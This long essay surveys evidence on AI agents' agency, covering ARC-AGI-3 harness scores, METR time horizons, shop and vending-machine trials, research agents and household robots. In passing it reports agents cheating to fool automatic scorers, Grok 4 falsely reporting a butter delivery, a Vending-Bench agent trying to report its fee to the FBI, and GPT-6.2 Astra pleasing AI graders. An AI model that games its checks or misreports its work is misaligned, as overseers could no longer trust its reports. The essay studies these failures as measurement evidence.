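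Developers could prepare a model for the hidden games without seeing them, by generating thousands of similar games, letting the model practice on them and rewarding it when it wins. The foundation tried to make this less useful by giving the hidden games different mechanics from the public ones. But anyone can still study the style of the public games, and a program can easily check whether a model has won. Wei and Karpathy expect fast progress when success is easy to check.

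An independent result suggests that this sort of practice explains part of the progress up to July. Guanghan Ning keeps a private benchmark, Witness, made up of interactive puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this fits training on puzzles of the same genre, although the Witness results can't show what Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning.

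Ning's observation matters because a model that states the rules before its first move has recognized the game and doesn't need to explore it. But the observation covers two puzzles and a model that scored 30 percent, and Astra's record is harder to explain by recognition. Astra finished nearly every level of 55 games that the designers had deliberately made unlike the published ones, which requires at least a broad ability to combine familiar elements in new ways. People taking the test also draw on years of experience with other games and puzzles.

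The games are also simpler than most situations in which people act. ARC Prize points out that they are deterministic and closed-ended, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. The same action in the same state always has the same result, so players never have to tell a bad choice from bad luck, as they would in a bandit task. The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, so a perfect score doesn't show how well a model would do at a job that lasts for days.

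### Whose memory counts

Astra's two scores differ by 37 points, and the harnesses differ mainly in what information they keep between moves. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning, and condenses the history when it becomes too long.

OpenAI had drawn attention to the problem in July, when it examined how GPT-5.6 Sol played. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so on each turn Sol had to work out the game again from a record of moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each picture has 4,096 cells, so at most 42 pictures fit within that limit, even at one character per cell. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3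 percent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

The foundation had originally refused to count scores that relied on a harness built for the games, because it held that a future general intelligence shouldn't need such help. It cited a harness that researchers at Duke University had developed on three public games. With this harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game and stayed at 0 on another. The foundation concluded that engineered harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. However, neither of those games was among the three that it says the researchers worked on, so the example shows that a harness can carry over to one new game and fail completely on another.

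In July, Chollet made a more useful distinction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he excludes harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. ARC Prize now publishes scores for both of its harnesses.

His distinction works because it depends on what the outside software contributes. If the software only stores text that the model wrote, the ideas in that text are the model's own. But in Krishnamurthy's bandit experiment, the software calculated the averages, which was part of the thinking. Software that contains a strategy for a game does more of the thinking, and in the extreme case it does all of it. The foundation published a program to show that replaying human moves scores 100 percent on the public games. Strands Agents, which makes agent software,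 claims a score of 99.95 percent for Opus 5 with the company's own harness, but that score would be little evidence of the model's ability if the company used the public games.

However, condensing a long history requires judgment about what to keep, so it isn't pure storage. The adapter also does more than preserve private reasoning. Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even when its reasoning setting was "none", which should leave little private reasoning to preserve. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this is 34 points more than Astra scored with the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. Most of the gain presumably came from how the adapter handled the history.

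Still, external memory explains much less of the progress than the headlines suggested. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two models had used different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra, the newer model, scored 62.7 percent. Astra was also far ahead when both models retained their reasoning. At the same reasoning setting, Sol scored 38.3 percent on the easier public games, while Astra scored over 98 percent on the harder set.

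If outside memory doesn't count as part of the model, Astra's score is 62.7 percent, which is above OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. The comparison is rough because that estimate is for the easier games, but the score makes it hard to argue that the model can't explore, form a plan and revise it. If the whole system counts, the score is nearly 100 percent. Either way, the best language-model agents can now pursue an assigned goal in an unfamiliar environment, at least when the environment is small and its rules are fixed. Only the bare network still lacks agency in this sense, and nobody would use it alone for this purpose.

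The results also weaken the difficulty claim. If learning the rules by acting required a mechanism that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce, we would expect a long delay between solving static puzzles and mastering the games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 percent on the puzzles in July, and Astra mastered the games in September. Erdil had said that rapid improvement on an agency benchmark he could trust would change his mind. The improvement was rapid, but how far to trust the benchmark depends on whether the same models can explore environments for which nobody could have built a practice version.

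## Long tasks done without help

Most paid work takes much longer than an ARC-AGI-3 game, and an early mistake can cause trouble days later. The length of the jobs an AI agent can finish alone is therefore a more direct test of whether it can keep pursuing a goal.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, expresses an agent's ability as a length of time. The 50 percent time horizon is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

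1. METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours average to two.
2. It puts a model in a harness and runs it six times on each task. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for runs that passed by cheating.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.

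The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50 percent horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an agent with h = 60 minutes and β = 1, the curve gives an 80 percent chance on a 15-minute task and a 20 percent chance on a four-hour one. Its 80 percent horizon is thus 15 minutes.

The horizon measures difficulty, and agents are usually much faster than people on the tasks they complete. For a task to count as long, its parts also have to depend on one another. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A more typical long task is debugging a system in which every fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

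### From 30 seconds to a working week

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates of the 50 percent horizon for successive models. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. The horizon was 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

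METR gave only a lower bound because its tasks had become too easy. Measuring a horizon requires tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks it completes. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its task set. METR (2026) had already enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 hours to 66 hours.

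Agents can also cheat by fooling the programs that automatically score their work, and as they get better at this, it becomes harder to measure what they can do. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated runs in which the model had cheated.

In November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human times behind the one-week figure are estimates, because few people will spend a week on a test task just to be timed.

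METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of their lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by at most 10 percent, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon reported as one working week could then be anywhere from two days to more than two weeks.

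This pace surprised even Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who follows the field closely and now works at METR. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours and gave only a 20 percent chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March she considered those forecasts much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). An analysis on LessWrong, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, had predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of the computing budget. METR's figures did not show this slowdown by November, since a doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth in a year.

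METR lists many reservations about its own benchmark. The tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people it times are new to each problem, so a two-hour task is two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who knows the project may need far less. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes further differences from ordinary work that METR acknowledges: the tasks involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, few limit the agent's resources, and few have penalties for mistakes. The tasks therefore leave out parts of agency that an employee depends on, such as negotiating with colleagues and noticing which errors can't be undone. Witkin concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace office workers, but that is too dismissive of a measure on which models have gone from tasks that take people seconds to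 tasks that take them days.

### What the 80 percent horizon adds

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that a 50 percent success rate has nothing to do with reliability, and that nobody would keep a clerk who failed half their assignments. He considers the 80 percent horizon, which is much shorter, more relevant. Comparing the two horizons also gives a clue about why agents fail.

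Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple model in 2025. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of getting through the whole task then halves with every additional h minutes:

P(success) = 2^(−t / h)

Setting P to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32h, so the 80 percent horizon should be about a third of the 50 percent horizon. METR first put Claude Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon at 289 minutes, which AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, rounds to 4 hours and 50 minutes. Ord's model predicts an 80 percent horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27.

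Other models also fall short. The figures for GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and those for the enlarged set of tasks come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model and set of tasks | 50% horizon (minutes) | 80% horizon that Ord's model predicts | 80% horizon measured | Measured ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, original set | 137 | 44 | 25 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original set | 289 | 93 | 27 | 0.09 |
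| Claude Opus 4.5, enlarged set | 294 | 95 | 49 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2, enlarged set | 354 | 114 | 66 | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, enlarged set | 720 | 232 | 70 | 0.10 |

Enlarging the task set nearly doubled the 80 percent horizon measured for the same model, Opus 4.5, so the exact size of its shortfall means little. The confidence interval for the 49-minute estimate runs from 21 to 105 minutes, which includes the 95 minutes that Ord's model predicts. A comment on LessWrong, *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, argued that the original Opus 4.5 figures were weak evidence of a widening gap between the two horizons. That seems right, but all five measurements fall on the same side of what Ord's model predicts, so chance probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

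The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon. In six runs of each task, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50 percent chance of success on every task, it would have had the same result in all six runs on only about 3 percent of them.

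A small change to Ord's model shows how much this matters. Suppose that 16 percent of tasks are beyond Opus 4.5 at any length, and that a constant risk per minute applies to the others. Then

P(success) = 0.84 × e^(−λt)

where λ is the risk per minute. The 80 percent horizon is now ln(0.84/0.8) / ln(0.84/0.5), or 0.094, of the 50 percent horizon. For a 50 percent horizon of 289 minutes, that comes to 27. The exact match is a coincidence of the numbers chosen, but it shows that a modest share of impossible tasks could produce a shortfall this large.

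The shape of METR's curve may also contribute. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty for AI was nearly flat across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. An agent that can do a two-minute task can probably do a 30-minute one, but going from 30 minutes to five hours is a much bigger step. An 80 percent horizon that falls within the flat stretch is hard to estimate, because a tiny change in the success rate moves it by many minutes.

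The measurements suggest that agents lack particular skills, which longer tasks are more likely to require. If Ord's model were right, their main weakness would instead be endurance, as one would expect of a system that can't hold on to a goal. The measurements don't rule out failures of agency, though. An agent that never checks whether its changes worked will fail the same tasks every time, and METR's scores don't show whether an agent failed for that reason or because it didn't know enough about databases.

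### Work on a screen

The same model can have very different time horizons in different kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used other groups' benchmarks to estimate horizons outside METR's own software tasks. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. An agent that could do two hours of programming might therefore manage only one to three minutes of clicking through menus.

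One of those benchmarks was OSWorld, which Xie and colleagues released in 2024. It has 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as spreadsheets, browsers and mail readers, and a script checks the computer afterwards to see if the agent did what it was told. People completed 72 percent of the tasks, and the best model at the time completed 12 percent. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 scored 75 percent on a corrected version of the benchmark.

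This difficulty looked like a lack of agency, but it was overcome within two years. Erdil and Barnett had cited an agent that couldn't find the button for the next page as evidence that agency was improving slowly. Programming agents and office agents need much the same ability to plan and recover from errors, but programming agents work in text. So a good part of the gap between them in 2025 probably came from difficulty reading the screen, as when Claude misread the colors in Wordle. The OSWorld result doesn't show that agents can do a day of office work, because most of the benchmark's tasks are short and each comes with a precise request.

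### Running a shop

In March and April 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude chose the stock, searched for suppliers, set prices and answered customers on the office's messaging system, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. Software around the model let it keep notes, because the shop's full history would not fit in its prompt.

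The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and customers talked it into discounts. For a time it told people to pay into an account that didn't exist. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claude to run the shop.

If asked, the model would probably have said that a shop shouldn't sell below cost, but as in the bandit experiments, it didn't act accordingly. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that in a second phase, with newer models and better tools, the business had mostly stopped losing money. It credited much of the improvement to requiring the agent to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. People had built into the harness a habit that an experienced shopkeeper already has, which is an easy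 remedy if they know in advance which habits a job needs.

A simulated business can be run many times. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs gave agents $500 and a simulated vending machine with a daily fee of $2. The agents had to find suppliers by email, order stock, set prices and collect the cash. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. But the model's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with.

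In one of the bad runs, the agent wrongly decided that its business had failed, then treated the continuing daily fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. Breakdowns like this often began when the agent misjudged a situation, for example by assuming that an order had arrived before it had, and never recovered. They didn't tend to happen when the model's prompt filled up, so running out of memory was not the obvious cause. Pursuing a goal over months of simulated time therefore depended on checking beliefs against events. The models tested are far behind current ones, so the trial is better evidence of how agents fail than of how often they fail now.

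### Freelance projects and office assignments

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, tests agents on work that clients had already paid freelancers to do. Its 240 projects come from fields such as architecture, game development, data analysis and video, and half of them had taken a person more than 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its result in place of the freelancer's. The best agent at publication succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects.

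Models that could do software tasks lasting several hours failed nearly all of these projects. The projects differ from METR's tasks in at least two ways. Many involve images, sound or three-dimensional models, and a person judges the result as a whole. Even within software, METR has found that performance drops substantially when people grade the whole result and not just the part a program can test. The 2.5 percent figure is a year old, so it isn't a guide to what agents could earn in late 2026.

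*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a more recent test of this kind. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This finding is harder to dismiss as out of date, but one small research organization's tasks and standards may not be typical.

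OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on agents in ordinary use. In September 2026 it reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks on which its agents succeeded had needed human intervention. In November it reported that agents completed nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks without intervention (TechRadar, *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*).

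| Human time needed | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. The length of task they could complete at a given success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months. These tasks were real work, not designed as tests, so the growth in METR's horizons can't be only a product of tidy benchmarks. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved.

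These figures also fit the explanation for the missing reliability. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so 46 percent would fall to 21 percent, but the measured figure is 35 percent. The kind of work affected success more than the length did. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the same data, gives agents' success rates as 79 percent for monitoring a training run, 72 percent for answering technical questions, 29 percent for building an environment for training or testing models, and 25 percent for writing code that runs finished models.

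In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam draws a less favorable conclusion from the OpenAI figures and similar ones from Google. He calculates that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Extrapolating METR's trend gives task lengths 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. He adds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

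Part of that gap comes from how people estimate the time. METR times people new to a project, and an expert on it might be up to ten times as fast. Allowing for the full factor of ten would reduce Naam's gaps to factors of about four and three. His comparison also relies on an extrapolated horizon, since METR had not measured the newest models at 80 percent. He is still right that a company deciding what to delegate should use the figures from real work. If an agent succeeds on half of all three-hour tasks but can't be trusted with a half-hour one, someone needs to read everything it produces.

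### Agents doing research

Research is a demanding test of agency because the researcher has to decide what to try next and often work for weeks before learning whether it was worth trying. Research is easiest to score when the goal is to improve a number. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR used interviews with two of them and estimates by an AI model to calculate that each further 1 percent of speed took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500.

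METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1 percent and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 percent, which is respectable because the record was already highly optimized. None of the six could spend more than $3,300 before a person would have been better value. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 percent of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but that many were unoriginal. The experiment shows that agents give a good return on the first few thousand dollars and a poor one after that, whereas people continue to find improvements.

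Most research has no numerical score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers had spent months on the questions, and they judged the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar result. Two cases are very few, and researchers may be especially strict about work on their own subject. Larger projects have nevertheless found the same combination of good engineering and unacceptable research.

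Some tasks in METR's November tests depended on judgment. In one, models designed evaluations for METR to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while every model from a year earlier was clearly below it. So judgment is improving too, but from a much lower level, and METR has too few of these tasks to measure how quickly.

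OpenAI's researchers describe a similar division of labor. They attribute the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra mostly to people, although one specialist in the first stage of training said an agent had suggested important ideas. By mid-October, over two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once. Agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour shifts a day for each researcher, at a median cost of about $2,400. A person was thus choosing the goals and judging the results for several agents. One researcher still felt better than the models at picking ideas but doubted that this would last long.

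Such an arrangement can speed up research considerably even if the agents have poor judgment. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a METR investigation inside Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Naam notes that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending accounts for much of the change. Outsiders can't determine how much of the acceleration came from AI while the evidence stays secret.

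### Better agents or better-defined work

These results could mean that agency is arriving gradually, as developers train models on longer and longer tasks. Alternatively, they could mean that models have become very good at work where somebody else supplies both the goal and a way to check the result, and that they will stay poor at everything else.

The trends support the first reading more strongly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with improvements in reasoning and tool use. The middle rungs of the ladder of agency require this persistence through errors. Models' success on the untidy requests of OpenAI's researchers also doubled on tasks of two to four hours and nearly tripled on longer ones. It should have stayed low if models were learning only to satisfy automatic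 checks.

The second reading better describes where agents can work unsupervised today. The most successful agents had a test suite, a score or a precise request, while the least successful had to satisfy a client, a METR researcher or a paper's authors. Wei and Karpathy would expect this pattern from training that rewards whatever a machine can check. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but finds it very difficult to work out what its user wanted, and that it seems skilled at pleasing an AI grader. This is one commentator's summary of mixed early reactions, but it describes the side effect one would predict from such training.

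However, goals can be "supplied" to different degrees, and ignoring this makes the second reading look stronger than it is. Employees also get their goals from someone else, but a good employee understands what the goal implies in cases that nobody mentioned. The ARC games tested this part of Constantin's 2023 argument only on a small scale. Current agents can work out these implications when fixing a software bug, because there are usually signs that something is wrong when a program is only half fixed. They do this much less well for a research question, because a weak paper doesn't produce errors as a faulty program does.

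Academic reviews don't yet settle which reading is right. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies of AI systems from mid-2025 or earlier and rated the evidence for agency "weakly plausible", its label for positive findings with serious limits. None of the studies showed convincingly that its results would hold outside the laboratory. Workplace figures avoid that weakness but lack controls, because nobody assigns tasks to agents at random.

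A better test would be to track the kinds of work agents now do worst. If their success rate at building training environments rose from 29 percent towards the 79 percent they achieve at monitoring, and developers hadn't trained models specifically for that work, that would be good evidence for the first reading.

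## Robots, vision and the physical world

METR's and OpenAI's measurements cover work with code, files and screens. Moravec's paradox is about the perception and movement of a one-year-old, so robots are a more direct test of it. Robots can now run, dance, kickbox and do backflips, but many still struggle to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water, as Fortune (2025) reported from a December conference.

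This odd order may arise because some tasks are easier to practice in simulation. A robot can rehearse a backflip millions of times in a simulator, where the floor is flat, only its own body moves, and a program can check whether it landed on its feet. Simulating every glass in every kitchen, including wet and nearly full ones, is much harder.

### How a robot turns a picture into a movement

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that receives camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Engineers usually start from a network that has already learned from pictures and text, so it can connect the word "sponge" with the sight of one. The robot then repeats four steps, several times a second:

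1. Cameras take pictures. Software cuts each picture into small squares and converts every square into a list of numbers, which the network handles much like a token of text.
2. The network also receives the instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and the current angles of the robot's joints.
3. It outputs a target position for each joint and for the gripper.
4. Motor controllers move the arm towards those targets, and the next pictures show the result.

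Some VLAs output the targets as tokens. If a joint can turn through 180 degrees and the designers divide that range into 256 steps, each step covers about 0.7 degrees. An arm with six joints and a gripper needs seven tokens for every movement. Other VLAs output the numbers directly, often for about a second of movement at a time.

The usual training method is behavioral cloning, the kind of imitation that Gwern's argument relies on. People operate the robot by remote control, and the network learns to predict their movements from the pictures and the instruction.

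The difficulty is getting enough recordings. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from a company that builds VLAs, points out that nobody posts instructions online for how to move an arm while cleaning a greasy pan, because people already know how and couldn't put it into words.

By contrast, text is abundant. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model that learned from about 15 trillion tokens of text and images in one stage of its training. If those tokens were all text, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 750 million hours to read them. Physical Intelligence trained its first VLA, in 2024, on roughly 10,000 hours of robot movement, and a competitor, Generalist AI, claimed in November 2025 to have 270,000 hours. Even the larger robot collection is thousands of times smaller, though the comparison is very rough because an hour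 of reading isn't equivalent to an hour of movement.

### The Robot Olympics

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for robots, after demonstrating them himself. The challenges were in five categories, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he wanted to shift attention from robots that dance and play sports to chores people would want a robot to do, such as laundry and cooking. He expected it to be years before robots could complete the challenges.

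Three months later Physical Intelligence published videos of its robots doing many of the 15 tasks, and presented the results as a test of Moravec's paradox. Scientific American counts 11 as completed. The company ran the demonstration on its own robots and took its own measurements.

| Category | Hardest task completed | Why not gold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doors | Gold: open a self-closing door and go through it | |
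| Laundry | Silver: turn a sock inside out | The gripper was too wide for a shirt sleeve |
| Tools | Gold: unlock a door with a key | |
| Fingertips | Silver: pick up after a dog, using a bag | Peeling an orange required a metal tool, which broke the rules |
| Wet work | Gold: wash a greasy pan | |

The robots succeeded in 52 percent of attempts on average. Physical Intelligence also measured how much of each task they finished, which averaged 72 percent. If every success counts as 100 percent, the failed attempts must have averaged about 42 percent. The company says it did not do everything it could to raise the success rate, and that the robots were often inconsistent.

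The most informative evidence is a comparison between two networks. Physical Intelligence took its general VLA, which had already been trained on many other robot tasks, and trained it further on recordings of each challenge, in most cases less than nine hours of them. It gave the same kind of training to a network that had been trained on pictures and text but had no earlier experience with robots. That network completed none of the tasks and averaged 9 percent progress. Learning other movements had therefore made new ones much easier to learn, which suggests that practice can build a general physical ability. However, outsiders have not checked the comparison, and the robots still needed recordings of each challenge, whereas a person who has done other chores doesn't need eight hours of lessons to turn a sock inside out.

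Physical Intelligence repeats the evolutionary explanation of the paradox but concludes that, in practice, the paradox is about scarce data. Its results support that reading, because a few hours of recordings were enough to teach a robot to handle a sock. So little data shouldn't have worked if manual skill required an algorithm that only evolution had found.

Robots do worse on longer tasks. In the BEHAVIOR challenge, which a Stanford group ran in 2025, entrants' programs controlled a two-armed robot in a realistic simulation of 50 household tasks, which also required it to find its way around the house. The organizers supplied 10,000 human demonstrations, over 1,200 hours in all. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), by the winning team, which built on one of Physical Intelligence's models, reports a score of 26 percent, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. The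 organizers did the scoring, which makes the figure more trustworthy than one a company reports for its own robots, but a simulated house gets some things wrong, especially how objects feel and slide.

Both results are now about a year old. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* still describes robots as struggling in unstructured environments, places that nobody has arranged for them. Holson has since set a second round of tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. One is to help a person carry a coffee table through a door that the robot has to open while holding the table. Another is to get into a car and fasten the seat belt. He requires an uncut video so that a team can't splice together its best moments, but it could still film 20 attempts and submit one.

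### Whether dexterity needs touch

Rodney Brooks, who built robots without a reasoning layer in the 1980s, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that robot companies collect pictures and joint positions but hardly any of the touch data they need. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. Brooks describes an experiment in which a person normally took about seven seconds to pick up and light a match, but roughly four times as long with numbed fingertips. He adds that networks learned speech and images only after engineers had spent decades finding good ways to record sounds and pictures. Touch has no comparable history, so he thinks more video won't supply the missing data.

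Holson had believed something similar when he chose his tasks. He thought spreading peanut butter would require a robot to feel force, and turning a sock would require a hand with many fingers. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes him on the result: "I was wrong on all those counts." Physical Intelligence's robots had used only cameras and pincers.

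This refutes the claim that such tasks are impossible without touch, which is a stronger claim than Brooks's own example supports. The person with numb fingers still lit the match, presumably by watching closely, but did so more slowly and with more difficulty. A lack of touch may similarly hamper a robot that fails about half the time. To test this, researchers could give two copies of a robot the same training, one with touch sensors and one without, and compare how often they drop things.

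Some academics share Brooks's doubts about data. *Physical Learning for Robotics* (Posa, 2025) describes the industry's investment as a bet on a single idea, that large-scale data will do for robots what it did for language, and notes that robots remain less dexterous than a toddler. Posa wrote this two months before the sock and key results, which make the bet look better than it did. But a toddler can also handle unfamiliar toys, and a test on 15 announced tasks doesn't measure that ability.

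### Language models in charge of a robot

A household robot often has two networks. An LLM works out what to do next, and a VLA carries out each movement. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested the LLM's part alone by giving it the job of delivering butter in an office. The robot was small and wheeled, with a camera and a laser scanner but no arms, so it didn't need a VLA. The LLM could drive, turn, take photographs, look at a map, drive to a point on it and exchange messages with people.

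Three people did the same tasks by remote control. They had the same tools and saw only what the robot's sensors showed, and nobody told them beforehand about the tasks or the layout of the building.

| Task | Best result by any model | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drive to the entrance and find the packages | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package contains the butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
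| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in stretches of at most 4 meters | 60% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 40% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall average of any model, 40 percent, while the people averaged 95 percent. Each model tried each task only five times, and Gemini's lead over Claude Opus 4.1, which averaged 37 percent, was one attempt in thirty. The gap between models and people is far too large for the small samples to explain.

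The failures had little to do with movement. Grok 4 reported that it had delivered the butter and drove back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter. No model detected that the recipient was missing. When planning a route, models repeatedly picked points in a straight line towards the kitchen, even though walls were in the way. Sharrock and colleagues attributed Claude's 60 percent on that task to luck, because its failed attempts happened to push the robot around the corner.

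The comparison separates bodily skill from agency, since the people and the models had the same wheels, camera and map. The people did better because they read the map correctly and checked whether the job was done. Reading the map takes perception and spatial reasoning, but checking is part of agency, and the models failed to do it, as Claude did in Wordle. The two weaknesses also made each other worse. In one test, a model correctly decided to warn people about some stairs, but it drove closer to photograph them and went over the edge.

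Google's Gemini ER 1.5, which has extra training for work with robots, scored only 27 percent. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that such training doesn't seem to improve practical intelligence. This is uncertain because they couldn't tell which Gemini model ER 1.5 was built on. It ran at about the same speed as the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, and if it was built on Flash, comparing it with Pro is unfair.

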